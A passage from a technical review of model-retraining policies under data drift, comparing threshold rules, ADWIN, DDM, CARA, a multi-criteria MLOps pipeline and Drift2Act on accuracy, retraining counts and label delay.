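The error threshold often used up its budget on random noise before the change and had nothing left afterwards. ADWIN used only about 30% of its budget on gradual drift, because the error rate rose too slowly to trigger it. The error threshold did best on recurring drift, but the difference from the schedule was not statistically significant. The changes always came at the midpoint, so the schedule was guaranteed to have about half its budget left.

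Slow deployment can also leave part of a retraining budget unused. If 520 records arrive while a new model is being trained and installed, but the schedule calls for a new model every 500 records, every second run has to be skipped and only about ten of 20 budgeted runs take place. The slow pipeline did help the threshold rule, whose accuracy after an abrupt change rose by 22 points because the wait between runs kept it from using up its budget too early.

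In Dasari's test, the choice of model had a larger effect than the choice of rule. When the classifier also made a small update after every record, none of 54 comparisons between rules showed a difference of practical importance, and never retraining did as well as any other rule. Dasari found this with a simple linear classifier that received the correct label immediately. Dasari did not test delayed labels, so the finding may not apply to loans or fraud.

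Two other groups found that fewer retraining runs can be enough. *Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models* (Mahadevan and Mathioudakis, 2023) takes into account what users ask about. In its example, a firm that predicts house prices gains little from retraining if prices change for studio flats but customers ask only about mansions. The paper's algorithm, CARA, estimates the harm of keeping the old model by counting its errors on newly labelled examples, giving more weight to those that resemble current questions. It then subtracts the same estimate for the model's training data. One version retrains when the result passes a threshold, the one that would have had the lowest cost on past data.

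On electricity prices this version retrained 2.4 times on average, compared with 20 for ADWIN and 11.6 for DDM. CARA was more accurate than these detectors only when the retraining cost was low, although the paper's abstract reports better accuracy. Averaged over all the retraining costs tested, its accuracy on electricity was 68%, compared with 72% for ADWIN and 73% for DDM. On forest types it was 66%, compared with 80% and 76%. CARA does achieve a lower total of errors and retraining costs, but the operator must be able to say how many errors a retraining run is worth.

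*A Multi-Criteria Automated MLOps Pipeline for Cost-Effective Cloud-Based Classifier Retraining* (Katalay, Dimandja and Masakuna, 2025) describes a pipeline that retrains a classifier when a weighted sum of six measures of change passes a threshold. Four of the measures, including the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic, measure changes in the data, and the other two track the model's accuracy and F1 score. Across seven datasets, the pipeline averaged 75% accuracy with 1.4 retraining runs, while a fixed schedule reached the same accuracy with three.

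An operator can't choose the right response from a single sum, because a broken sensor can raise it as much as a real change in customers. The pipeline retrains in either case. The formula also uses the absolute change in accuracy, so an improvement counts toward retraining as much as an equal decline.

Drift2Act, the method most similar to RAR, chooses among seven actions (Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues, 2026, *Drift-to-Action Controllers*). It estimates the probabilities of no drift, covariate shift, concept drift and a change in one subgroup, and favors the actions that suit the most likely of these. The actions with the lowest assigned costs adjust the model's confidence scores or adapt the model slightly. Rollback has an assumed cost of 1.5 units and retraining 12, so rollback costs one eighth as much as retraining, compared with one fifth in RAR, where the costs are also assumed.

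Drift2Act handles label delay by requesting labels for a small random sample of recent records and using them to calculate an upper limit on the current error rate. Suppose the operator tolerates a 20% error rate and finds 10 errors in a sample of 100. A simple 95% limit is then 10% plus √(ln 20 / 200), or 22%, so the operator can't be confident that the error rate is below 20%. With 20 errors in 200 records, the limit is 18.7%, and the model can stay in use. Drift2Act's own limit has to hold at every moment, so it needs somewhat more labels. When the limit is too high, the system hands cases to people and schedules a rollback or retraining.

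On tissue images from several hospitals, Drift2Act never exceeded the tolerated error rate without protection in place, and its total cost was 24.6 units. Scheduled retraining did so nine times at a cost of 41.5, and a version of Drift2Act without the upper limit did so seven times at a cost of 18.7. Labels arrived only 50 steps late in these tests, compared with 800 records in RAR's. All the systems compared had the same estimates of the type of drift, so the results show the value of checking a few labels, not of knowing the cause. Drift2Act has no type for corrupt inputs, so it would have to classify a failed join as some form of drift.
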